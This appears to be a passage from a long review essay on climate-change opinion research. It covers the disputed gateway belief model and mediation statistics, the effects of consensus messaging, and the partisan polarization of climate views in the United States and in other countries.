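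| Humans cause it | +4.0 | +0.5 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Worry | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| Support for action | +1.7 | −0.2 | +2.1 | +0.5 |

The differences in worry and in belief that humans are causing climate change were statistically significant, but the differences in belief that it is happening and in support for action were not. Kahan concluded that the study contained no evidence that the message increased support for action, which was its main purpose.

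Kahan's other major objection was that the researchers had misspecified their statistical model. In the published model, the message has an arrow only to perceived agreement. The researchers estimated all the other coefficients across the whole sample, whether or not people had seen the message. These coefficients are therefore correlations, and they could have come out the same even if the message had not changed anyone's support. Kahan also criticized the question about human causation, which told participants to assume that climate change is happening. Someone who denies that the planet is warming could give a higher answer to that question while still denying it.

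Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017) that a control group of 115 was too small to reveal modest effects. They pointed to a different test, in which 40% of the message group and 21% of the control group increased their support by more than the median change, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also said they had originally drawn arrows from the message to every outcome, but removed them because the arrows added nothing significant once the model included perceived agreement.

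The reply also used one of Kahan's own arguments against him. When critics objected that cultural worldviews explained just 1.6% of the variation in attitudes to gun control, he and a co-author had answered that small differences between individuals can have large political consequences.

Kahan was right about the reporting, and the small size of the control group doesn't justify the original claim. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on support runs from roughly −0.5 to 4.7 points, so the data are compatible with a slight loss of support and with a gain several times larger than the chain implies. The result is therefore inconclusive, but the 2015 paper reported that every hypothesis was confirmed. For the same reason, Kahan's data could not establish that the message had no effect. Removing the extra arrows was also harder to justify than it sounds, because with so few people in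 the control group, an arrow could represent an important effect and still not be statistically significant.

### How an indirect effect can be significant on its own

The most technical part of the dispute concerned mediation. Researchers in this field often use "direct effect" to mean the whole difference between people who saw a message and people who didn't, which is strictly the total effect, the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Kahan argued that without a total effect on support there was nothing to mediate. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that statisticians no longer required a total effect for mediation, and reported a significant indirect effect on support of 0.50 points, almost the same as the 0.51 above.

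*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) gives an unusually clear example of a message that had an indirect effect on belief but no detectable total effect. Some New Zealand psychology students were told that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, which raised their average estimate of that agreement from 79% to 92%. Their own belief in human-caused climate change then averaged 5.47 on a seven-point scale, against 5.44 in the control group. The indirect effect through perceived agreement was 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.27.

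This can happen partly because the indirect effect is estimated more precisely than the total effect. People's support for climate action varies for many reasons unrelated to the message, and that variation makes the total effect harder to estimate. The indirect effect combines a large, easily measured change in perceived agreement with coefficients estimated from everyone in the sample. In the 2015 study, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) was about 1.3 points for the total effect and only 0.12 for the indirect effect, so an indirect effect of half a point could be significant even though a total effect of two points was not.

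Another possibility is that a message persuades people by correcting their estimates but also irritates them, so the two effects cancel out. Kerr and Wilson's figures would fit this, since a total effect of 0.03 and an indirect effect of 0.16 leave a direct effect of about −0.13.

But an analysis can also find an indirect effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a leaflet teaches people a gym's opening hours, and the proportion who know them rises by 50 percentage points. People who know the hours go to the gym two more times a month than people who don't, mostly because they learned the hours by going. Multiplying 0.5 by 2 gives an indirect effect of one extra visit a month, which would be statistically significant in a large enough sample, even if the leaflet didn't change how often anyone went. Because the total effect would then be zero, the analysis would also give a direct effect of minus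 one visit, as though the leaflet had put people off as well.

Van der Linden and colleagues reduced this problem by relating changes in one answer to changes in another, which removes lasting differences between people. It doesn't remove temporary influences, such as a more agreeable mood the second time, which might lead someone to give higher answers to every question.

A significant indirect effect supports the claim that if thinking more scientists agree really does make people more convinced, then the message has some influence by that route. It doesn't show that people who see the message end up more convinced than people who don't. That difference is the total effect, which a campaign needs to know when deciding whether to spend money on the message.

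Kerr and Wilson did find a total effect when the subject was genetically modified food. Students who read that 97% of food scientists consider it safe raised their average estimate of agreement from 57% to 87%, and rated its safety at 4.37 out of 7, compared with 4.02 in the control group. These students had much more to learn about what scientists think, although Kerr and Wilson warn that 97% is unlikely to be the true figure. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages also increased support for "socially good" artificial intelligence, though experts may agree far less about the risks of AI.

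### The larger replication

*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) repeated the disputed 2015 study with a proper control group. It divided 6,301 Americans almost equally between the message and an unrelated word puzzle. This time the message had a significant total effect on every outcome.

| Outcome | Message group minus control | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement (0–100) | 16.2 | 0.88 |
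| Global warming is happening (1–7) | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Humans cause it (1–7) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The researchers had first posted results from this replication online in 2016, and Kahan objected in his critique the following year that a huge sample makes even trivial effects statistically significant. That is true, but a larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of an effect's size. The estimate here only partly supports each side, because the message does increase support, but only by the equivalent of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

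Participants may have just repeated the number they had read. In the 2015 study, nearly a third of those who saw the message answered exactly 97% afterwards. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a reanalysis of data from the replication and the 27-country test, examines this possibility. It finds that the message corrected misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please the researchers. People who answered 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than people who gave another number, which should not have happened if they were only repeating it. This second finding is weaker evidence, because people who already trusted scientists may have been more likely both to accept the number and to be persuaded by it.

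Experiments of this kind last only minutes, so researchers have also followed people over several months. In a separate 2018 study, Kerr and Wilson questioned 356 students twice, about five months apart, and found that perceived agreement did not predict later belief. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018), in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs*, found the opposite in a representative American panel, which had 1,263 members in March 2015 and 905 that September. Perceived agreement in March predicted belief in September (a standardized coefficient of 0.24), but belief in March also predicted perceived agreement in September (0.16), and the difference was not quite significant. People seem to infer the facts from what scientists think, and also what scientists think from their own beliefs. The second tendency would inflate any correlational estimate of the chain.

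### Do conservatives resist the message?

Kahan reanalyzed the 2015 data and found that the message raised Republicans' estimates of scientific agreement by about 28 points and Democrats' by 6. Republicans' estimates started lower, so they had more room to rise. But Republicans' support for action did not rise significantly more than Democrats' did. In the replication, conservatives and people who rejected climate change moved further toward the consensus than others did.

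The evidence casts doubt on the prediction that telling people that scientists agree will drive the parties apart. The best support for that prediction came from a 2016 study by Cook and Lewandowsky, in which the message backfired among Americans with strong free-market views. When they and a colleague tested the message again on a larger American sample, it did not backfire, and it partly offset the influence of free-market ideology.

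The message could still annoy people without reversing their beliefs. Psychologists call this reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to limit their freedom to decide. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported in 2019 that the consensus message increased reactance among people who questioned climate change, especially Republicans, but not overall. According to Rode (2022), they also found that this reactance was associated with lower support for climate policy among skeptical Republicans and Independents. This is another indirect effect, so it has the weaknesses described above.

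In *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019), van der Linden and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding in a large national sample. They concluded that the message does not cause reactance, though conservatives considered it more manipulative than liberals did. Researchers who later combined the two sides' procedures did find reactance, particularly among Republicans and people who do not believe in human-caused climate change.

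Asking people for their beliefs before showing them the message may affect how they respond to it. The gateway experiments do this, and the 27-country team explains that guessing the percentage first makes the message more effective because it draws attention to the gap between the guess and the answer. A person who has just guessed 60% may be curious about the real number, but someone who has just said that climate change is a hoax may feel contradicted. Outside a survey, nobody asks people for an estimate before showing them an advertisement, so experiments that ask first could overestimate or underestimate the message's usual effect.

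Whatever its cause, the irritation doesn't appear to outweigh the message's benefits for Republicans in general. Rode pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found a small positive effect on climate attitudes (0.09 standard deviations) that did not differ significantly by party. The message could still backfire among the party's most committed skeptics, since an average for the whole party could hide this.

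### Evidence from other countries

Nearly all of these participants were American. The 27-country test found the same pattern elsewhere, with perceived agreement changing far more than personal beliefs. The estimated effect on support for public action was *d* = 0.02 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.08). This is compatible with the American replication's 0.09 only if the true effect in these samples is at the lower end of the range that study suggests. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day, so seeing a high number cannot by itself explain the results.

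A third group read the 97% message and also read that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The addition did not increase worry, support for action or even the belief that climate change is a crisis, compared with the 97% message alone. Participants had already guessed 84% on average, so there was little to correct. Readers can also infer from the 88% figure that about one expert in eight does not agree, which may make it less persuasive than 97%.

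This test could not examine the chain itself, because it didn't measure personal beliefs before the message. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies that could, with 12,975 participants in total. It found that the model fits the data well and that the message significantly increases beliefs, worry and support for action. However, nearly half of those participants came from the 6,301-person replication, so the analysis is not much of an independent check on it. A model can also fit well even if it gets the direction of some effects wrong, because different causal explanations can produce the same correlations.

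In two earlier meta-analyses, telling people that scientists agree raised perceived agreement by 0.56 standard deviations and shifted climate attitudes by 0.09 to 0.12. One of them, which covered many kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action. The message seems to have less effect where most people already accept climate change. In two German studies, it improved people's estimates of scientific agreement but did not change their wider climate attitudes.

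Even these small gains may fade. In an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov that Kahan describes, the message made Americans more inclined to think that humans are causing climate change, but six months later their answers no longer differed significantly from their original ones. Repeating the message might help people who keep hearing the opposite. For everyone else, it probably helps less each time, since in the 27-country test the message worked best on people who didn't already know it.

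### Running the chain in reverse

If perceived agreement is a gateway, misinformation that lowers it should also lower belief and support. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) tests this by reanalyzing two experiments with the Oregon petition, a debunked document in which more than 31,000 supposed American scientists deny human-caused climate change.

In the smaller experiment, 207 people saw the 97% message, and about half of them saw the petition a week later. The petition group estimated scientific agreement at 83%, compared with 90% for the others. The petition group was also slightly less sure that climate change is happening, but its members' worry and support for action did not differ significantly from the others'. Seeing the correct figure first may have weakened the petition's effect.

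The larger experiment, with 755 people, did not have this complication. The petition lowered perceived agreement by 9 points and reduced every other outcome too. Support for action fell by 0.20 on a seven-point scale. This was more than twice the gain from the 97% message in the American replication, although the samples are too different for a strict comparison.

The detailed results fit the chain less well. Lower perceived agreement was not linked to significantly lower belief or worry, so the first step did not hold. Lower perceived agreement was linked to lower support directly, rather than through the beliefs that the model puts in between. The petition's direct effect on support (a standardized coefficient of −0.09) was also larger than its indirect effect (−0.05).

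A likely explanation is that, besides misstating how many scientists agree, the petition denies that humans are changing the climate and may make climate policy look like a fraud. Kerr and Wilson tested a message without this extra content, telling students that only 63% of climate scientists agree. The message lowered the students' estimates of agreement by 11 points, about as much as the petition did, but had no detectable effect on their beliefs about the climate.

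## How climate became a party issue in the United States

In 1997, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to believe that global warming had begun. The polling organization Gallup has asked Americans many times since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin, and the table shows the percentage of each party's supporters who answered that they already have. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from the sociologist Riley Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* (2008), those for 2017 from Norman's *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* (2017), and the most recent from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

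| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | about 60% | about 49% | 11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2017 | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| 2018 | 82% | 34% | 48 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Norman gives a margin of error of plus or minus 7 points for each party in 2017, so chance may explain part of the jump a year later. The long-term trend is far too large to be explained by chance. Between 1997 and 2008, most of the change was among Democrats, whose figure rose 30 points while the Republican figure fell 6. Since then, the Republican figure has fallen another 13 points and the Democratic figure has risen another 6.

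On another Gallup question, about the cause of the warming, Republicans shifted more than Democrats. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed pollution from human activities. By 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%, a gap of 62 points.

Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports a smaller gap of 54 points, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans saying that human activity is the main cause. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Gallup's question, which NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026) reproduces, offers a choice between human activities and natural changes. Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they aren't sure, and 29% gave one of those answers. Comparing an early Gallup figure with a late Pew one would therefore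 suggest a trend that never happened. Within Pew's own series, the gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. Among Republicans, about four in ten of those under 30 say that humans are the main cause, compared with 8% of those 65 and over.

### The autumn of 1997

Two national surveys were conducted before and after the gap between the parties began to open. In October 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration started a campaign to build support for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, interviewed 688 Americans just before the campaign and another 725 just after the treaty conference. Meanwhile, the number of television stories about global warming rose from 12 in three months to 224.

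National opinion hardly changed. The share who thought the world had been warming was 77% before the campaign and 79% after it. But the views of self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew further apart.

| | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 |
| It will warm in the future | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 |
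| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

Strong partisans made up only part of each sample, so the individual figures are imprecise. But the direction is the same in all four rows, and few people change party within three months, so most of the shift probably came from people changing their minds rather than their party. More people said they had thought about global warming, but the share who felt they knew a lot about it did not grow, so it is not clear that people had learned much.

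### Elite cues

Krosnick and colleagues attribute the split to leading politicians. Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, championed the cause, while prominent Republicans expressed doubt. These were elite cues, meaning signals from politicians, parties or other prominent figures that supporters use to form opinions. Hardly anyone has time to check climate science, so following a trusted leader is an easy way to reach a view. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) cites the political scientist John Zaller's argument that the public stays fairly undivided while leaders agree and splits along ideological lines when leaders disagree. Cues can also repel opponents, since a Republican who hears a Democrat demand action on the climate may conclude that the cause belongs to the other side.

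Following a leader's cue differs from identity-protective cognition because a voter can do it without fearing what friends will think. The two explanations also differ on which voters should be most divided. People have to hear a cue before they can follow it, so cue-following should produce the widest gap among those who keep up with politics.

The evidence mostly supports this. In Gallup's 2010 data, Guber found that Democrats who said they understood global warming worried more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that following the news was perhaps the best predictor of climate doubt among conservatives but had no connection with their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science would not produce that difference. In the 1997 surveys,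 however, the split was greater among people who said they knew little about global warming, perhaps because the better informed had already made up their minds.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans were reacting against Democrats more than following their own leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly measure starting in 1986. They used software to count party voices and other possible influences in news coverage. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were correlated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

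### Who moved first

Politicians also follow voters, and a senator who hears doubts from constituents may start to voice them. Researchers try to use timing to tell which group is influencing the other. Suppose that Democratic leaders speak about the climate twice as often one spring, and Republican skepticism rises by 4 points that summer. If this pattern recurs, and skepticism doesn't rise before leaders start speaking more, then leaders are probably influencing voters.

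In the United States, the parties in Congress broadly moved apart on the environment before the public did. Dunlap describes a modest party difference in environmental votes in Congress from 1970, which became much larger after Republicans won the House in 1994. Among the public, Democrats were typically only about 10 points more favorable to environmental spending until the mid-1990s, and the gap began to widen later that decade. In a 2002 memo, the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republican candidates on how to reassure voters that they cared about the environment. The candidates would not have needed this advice if their voters had already shared their skepticism.

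Statistical studies reach a similar conclusion, but with less certainty than their wording suggests. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) examined the years from 2002 to 2010 and found that elite cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern, while publicizing scientific information had very little effect and extreme weather had none. When two of the three extended the analysis through 2013, weather did have an effect. They warned that their fullest model probably had too many variables for its 52 quarterly readings, so it may partly reflect chance patterns in those years. Both analyses explain the country's average level of concern, not why the parties diverged.

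Timing can mislead in other ways. Politicians commission private polls and may speak in anticipation of a shift that public surveys record only months later. If voters react to a speech within a fortnight, quarterly figures can't show which came first. A party's leaders may also be following its donors and activists, whose views barely affect the average for all its supporters. One event can also move both politicians and voters. The Kyoto treaty gave politicians a reason to speak and voters a reason to think about fuel prices. Experiments avoid these problems by assigning cues at random. They show that a cue can change opinions, but not how much of the partisan gap, which grew over three decades, came from cues.

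### Organized doubt

Many writers blame a campaign to discredit climate science. The best-known account is Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which traces the work of a small group of scientists in disputes over issues from tobacco smoke to global warming. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* likewise says that corporations and conservatives spent large sums to spread uncertainty about the danger.

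Researchers disagree about how much the campaign affected voters, though its existence is not seriously disputed. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula say there is relatively little evidence that it reached the public directly in a meaningful way. News coverage from late 1997 gives them some support. Krosnick and colleagues found that 79% of television stories and 61% of newspaper stories asserted at least once that warming was real, while only 8% and 15% expressed outright doubt. However, they did not count talk radio or paid advertisements, where people were likely to encounter the campaign.

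George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replied in the same debate that counting messages misses how persuasive they are. He argues that a confident performer with a good story will persuade people more than a nervous scientist full of caveats. This is plausible, but to establish it, researchers would need to compare audiences who heard the performers with audiences who did not.

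Organized efforts to cast doubt on climate science may have worked mainly through politicians. Dunlap suggests that the conservative campaign, much of it aimed at Gore, helped turn Republican leaders into skeptics, and that ordinary Republicans then followed them. If so, a study that attributes most of the effect to elite cues does not rule out industry influence, because industry money came earlier in the same causal chain. A statistical model that includes both would attribute the effect to whichever influenced voters more directly.

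### Dislike of the remedy

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in 2014 that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, which they called solution aversion. For example, a conservative who opposes new taxes and regulations hears that global warming requires both, and finds it easier to doubt the warming than to accept those policies. An experimenter can test this idea by keeping the description of the problem the same and changing only the proposed policy. If Republicans believe in the problem more when the solution is nuclear power than when it is a carbon tax, their disbelief depends partly on the solution.

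The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* similarly argues that environmental campaigns drove conservatives away with an agenda of carbon caps and renewable energy subsidies.

Solution aversion would explain why opinion divided when it did. Global warming had been in the news since the hot summer of 1988, but the parties split when a treaty attached a specific and expensive remedy to it. However, the party cues arrived in the same weeks, so the timing doesn't show which of the two divided opinion. The 1997 surveys also fit the theory poorly. Among strong Republicans, belief in future warming fell 11 points, but support for limiting air pollution by business fell only 4 points, to 80%. If hostility to regulation had caused the doubt, support for regulation should have fallen at least as clearly. Perhaps people were thinking of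 smog rather than carbon dioxide. There is a similar puzzle in Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), where 54% of Republicans support US participation in international climate efforts, more than twice the share who think humans are the main cause of climate change.

### The wider sorting of the parties

The parties have also diverged on many other issues, so some of the climate gap may have little to do with climate. Guber compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 on how much people worried about six environmental problems, including water pollution and the loss of rain forests. She added up each person's answers to get a worry score from 0 to 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, income, education, race and sex. The difference was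 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

Norman's figures for 2017 show how much more climate divided the parties than other topics did. The table gives the share of each party that worried "a great deal" about each topic.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming or climate change | 66% | 18% | 48 |
| Air pollution | 63% | 28% | 35 |
| Disappearing rain forests | 56% | 25% | 31 |
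| Race relations | 59% | 29% | 30 |
| Polluted drinking water | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| Illegal immigration | 26% | 54% | −28 |

If the general partisan divide on the environment is around 30 points, factors specific to climate change would account for less than 20 points of the climate divide. This estimate is rough because the dispute over climate change may itself have turned Republicans against environmental causes in general.

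Some people may have changed parties rather than opinions. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reports that Dunlap and his colleague Aaron McCright attribute the divergence to people choosing a party that suits their views. Party-switching alone cannot account for the first decade, because it would not have changed the share of all Americans who thought warming had begun, which rose from 48% in 1997 to 61% in 2008. The share was also 61% in 2026, so party-switching could have produced much of the later widening. Gallup interviews different people each year, so its polls cannot show whether individuals changed their parties or their opinions.

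### The dispute over Al Gore

Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in May 2006. The Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes summaries of academic research, says the film raised public concern strongly but briefly. In *An inconvenient truth about "An Inconvenient Truth"* (2017), Stecula and Merkley argue that it probably also helped turn Republicans against its message, because they saw Gore as a Democratic politician they disliked. Brulle's results concern average worry rather than the gap between the parties, so they can't rule out that Gore caused the polarization, although Brulle told Planetsave, an environmental news site, that they should "close down forever" that idea.

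The partisan gap over whether warming had begun was already 11 points in 2001, and strong partisans had split in 1997, so Gore's film did not start the division. It is harder to judge whether the film widened the gap. Republican belief in human causes fell from 52% in 2003 to 42% in 2008, which is consistent with a backlash. But the share of Republicans who expected global warming to threaten them seriously in their lifetimes rose in 2008, to 29%. The steepest recorded fall in Republican belief that warming had begun, from 41% to 29%, came between 2008 and 2010, after the publicity had faded and during a deep recession. Guber suspects that Gore helped to politicize the issue, but in her data, worry about air and water pollution fell alongside worry about warming in those years. A backlash against a climate film would not obviously reduce worry about pollution.

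The argument that Gore himself helped make climate a party issue is stronger than the argument that his film did, because he was also one of the two leading voices in the 1997 campaign. But Clinton would have promoted the treaty without him. Conservative commentators also spent years attacking Gore, and Republicans who came to distrust him may have been responding to those attacks.

### What better messages would have needed

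Information apparently mattered too little to Republicans for better wording to have prevented the division. *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) reports that the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39% in 1997 to 56% in 2008, while the share who thought warming had begun fell from 47% to 41%. Belief might have fallen further if fewer Republicans had learned what most scientists thought, but learning it did not keep the parties from dividing.

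Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland found in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* that crediting a climate appeal to Republican or military leaders can make it more effective. The Republicans' 2008 presidential nomination of John McCain, a senator who had proposed legislation to reduce carbon emissions, was a rough test of this. Dunlap wondered whether the party's voters would follow him on climate, but two years later fewer of them believed that warming had begun. McCain lost the election and many other Republicans contradicted him, so this is weak evidence of what a united party leadership could have achieved.

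Such unity was missing, and communicators could not create it. A president who wants a treaty has to argue for it in public, and because the president in 1997 was a Democrat, his support marked the treaty as a Democratic cause however well he phrased it. If the treaty's cost put Republicans off, the remedy was a different treaty. The best opportunity probably came before that October, when 68% of strong Republicans thought the world had been warming and 84% wanted limits on air pollution by business. To keep that support, Republican leaders would have had to back some climate policy while their voters were still willing to accept one.

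## Why climate opinion divides some countries more than others

In most countries, people's politics do little to predict whether they think humans are warming the planet. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey, whose work DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Interests 'Coached' Conservatives to Reject Climate Science* (2018) describes, led a 2016 online survey of 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories. His team correlated skepticism about human-caused climate change with five measures: left–right position, liberal–conservative position, individualism, support for hierarchy, and belief in four conspiracy theories. The United States had the largest correlation on every measure and was the only country where all five were statistically significant. About three-quarters of all the correlations were not significant. The correlation between belief in conspiracy theories and climate skepticism was 0.22 among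 Americans but averaged −0.02 across the 25 samples.

The team excluded 1,291 people who failed an attention check, which left about 160 participants per country, so a single country's correlation could easily be off by 0.15 in either direction. The correlation with left–right position was significantly larger in the United States than in every other country except Australia, so the United States may be at the far end of a range rather than in a category of its own.

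The table combines these correlations with 2025 survey results from Pew Research Center (2025) on whether respondents see climate change as a major threat to their country.

| | Skepticism and right-wing position, 2016 | Skepticism and conspiracy belief, 2016 | "Major threat", left, 2025 | "Major threat", right, 2025 | Left–right gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.22 | 84% | 20% | 64 |
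| Australia | 0.30 | 0.06 | 84% | 37% | 47 |
| Germany | −0.04 | 0.12 | 83% | 49% | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 0.02 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| South Africa | 0.07 | −0.08 | 60% | 53% | 7 |

Germany looks undivided in one survey and quite divided in the other, partly because the first asked what causes climate change and the second asked how threatening it is. *Growing Polarisation* (Coffé, Crawley and Givens, 2026), which used a panel study that ran until 2022, also found that ideological groups in Germany had moved further apart since 2016. In Australia, by contrast, the gap was already 44 points in 2022, when 91% of the left and 47% of the right saw climate change as a major threat, according to The Dirt's *New global survey climate change is the top threat* (2022). Both sides have become less concerned since then.

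"Left" and "right" also mean different things in different places. In India, people on the right were less skeptical than people on the left (−0.20). In *Political ideology and views about climate change in the European Union*, McCright, Dunlap and Marquart-Pyatt (2016) analyzed surveys from before the 2008 financial crisis and found that people on the left believed more strongly in climate change and supported action more than people on the right in 14 Western European countries, but not in 11 formerly communist ones. The researchers attributed this to climate change not being a prominent political issue in the formerly communist countries and to people there understanding the two labels differently. Poland no longer fits that pattern. In Pew's 2025 survey, its left–right gap was 44 points, and the share of the Polish right who saw climate change as a major threat had fallen from 63% to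 40% in three years. Pew switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews during that time, which may explain some of the fall.

### Disagreeing about the danger and disagreeing about the bill

A country can have few skeptics and still be divided. Tranter and Booth (2015), in *Scepticism in a changing climate*, compared 14 countries and found that skepticism was at least as common in Australia, Norway and New Zealand as in the United States. DeSmog's *Which Advanced Country Has the Most Climate Sceptics?* reports from their study that 17% of Australians were skeptics, compared with 15% of Norwegians, 12% of Americans, 10% of Britons and 2% of Spaniards. Yet Pew found a wider left–right gap over the threat of climate change in Spain (31 points) than in the United Kingdom (22). The surveys are years apart, but they suggest that people can disagree about how much climate change matters even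 when almost all of them accept it.

*Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries* (Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, 2024) tracks partisan disagreement in 36 countries, using surveys from 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2020. Respondents rated how dangerous climate change is for the environment and answered three questions about how willing they were to accept much higher prices, much higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment. For each country and year, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers party support could account for, with a score near 0 if it doesn't help predict answers and 1 if it predicts them perfectly.

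The score for the danger clearly rose in 14 countries: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and nine in Western Europe, including Germany. It stayed low in the other 22. The score for the costs also rose in 14 countries, but not the same ones. In the English-speaking countries, party supporters divided faster and further over the danger, whereas in Western Europe the division over costs tended to be deeper. The difference is clearest in Czechia, where party supporters hardly differ on the danger, but their division over costs is more than three-quarters as deep as their division over economic questions such as income inequality.

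In most of these countries, existing disagreements had come to follow party lines (partisan sorting), but the public as a whole did not disagree more than before. The cost questions mention the environment rather than the climate, so some of the division over costs may be about other environmental rules.

*Conservatives are less accurate than liberals at recognizing false climate statements* (Spampatti, Hahnel and Brosch, 2024) reports a similar distinction in data pooled from 12 countries. People further to the right were somewhat more likely to accept false statements that favored delaying climate action (a correlation of about 0.17). They were no worse at recognizing true statements that supported action, unless they had just read a batch of disinformation.

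British politics has since moved toward a dispute over cost. Caldwell and colleagues found no clear rise in division over costs in Britain by 2020. In 2023, the government delayed several climate measures because of their cost but said it remained committed to combating climate change. Down To Earth's *People with neoliberal views are less likely to support climate-friendly policies* reports that Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, has called the national net-zero target "impossible". Evidence that warming is real won't settle this dispute, because a voter can accept it and still object to the cost of climate policies.

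### Explanations and the countries that don't fit them

Hornsey attributes the differences between countries to fossil-fuel dependence. In his data, right-wing politics and skepticism were more closely linked in countries with higher carbon emissions per person, which he treats as a rough measure of how much a country stands to lose by cutting emissions. The United States, Australia and Canada fit this pattern well. South Korea is an exception, since it emits more per person than Germany or the United Kingdom but had a correlation of 0.00 between right-wing politics and skepticism. Switzerland emits far less per person than any of these countries, yet supporters of its different parties have clearly moved apart on how dangerous climate change is.

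A country's party system seems to affect which voters disagree about climate change more than whether they disagree. The Conversation's *Why people around the world fear climate change more than Americans do* suggests that a two-party system might encourage people to see the issue as a choice between two camps. But the Netherlands, with more than a dozen parties in parliament, has a left–right gap of 39 points in Pew's survey, while South Korea, where two parties dominate, has a gap of 15. Caldwell and colleagues recalculated their scores after sorting voters only into green voters, right-wing populist voters and everyone else. Differences between these groups accounted for nearly all of the growing division over the danger of climate change in Germany, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland, but for little or none of it in the United States and Britain, where supporters of the mainstream parties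 had moved apart.

Radical-right parties seem to be an important source of division over climate change in much of Western Europe. Among Germans with a favorable view of Alternative for Germany (AfD), 25% call climate change a major threat, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view, according to Pew Research Center's *Global climate change as a threat* (2025). Such a party can deepen partisan division simply by growing. Suppose its supporters rate the danger one point lower than everyone else on a five-point scale, and the variance of all answers is 1. If they make up 5% of the public, party support accounts for 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5%, of the variation. If the party grows to 20% by attracting voters who already share its supporters' views, that share rises to 0.20 × 0.80, or 16%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the climate.

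Right-wing populist parties may also change their voters' views on climate. Kulin, Johansson Sevä and Dunlap (2021), in *Nationalist ideology, rightwing populism, and public views about climate change in Europe*, link nationalist attitudes to voting for these parties, so some voters may join for the nationalism and adopt the climate skepticism later. Kim, Henry and colleagues, in *Populism's Many Faces*, find that both parties and individual attitudes play a role across 26 countries. But a strong radical right doesn't always bring a deep divide. Italy has several right-wing populist parties, one of which leads the government, yet 65% of Italians on the right see climate change as a major threat, only 15 points fewer than on the left. The gap is much wider in the United States and Australia, though neither has a large separate party of this kind.

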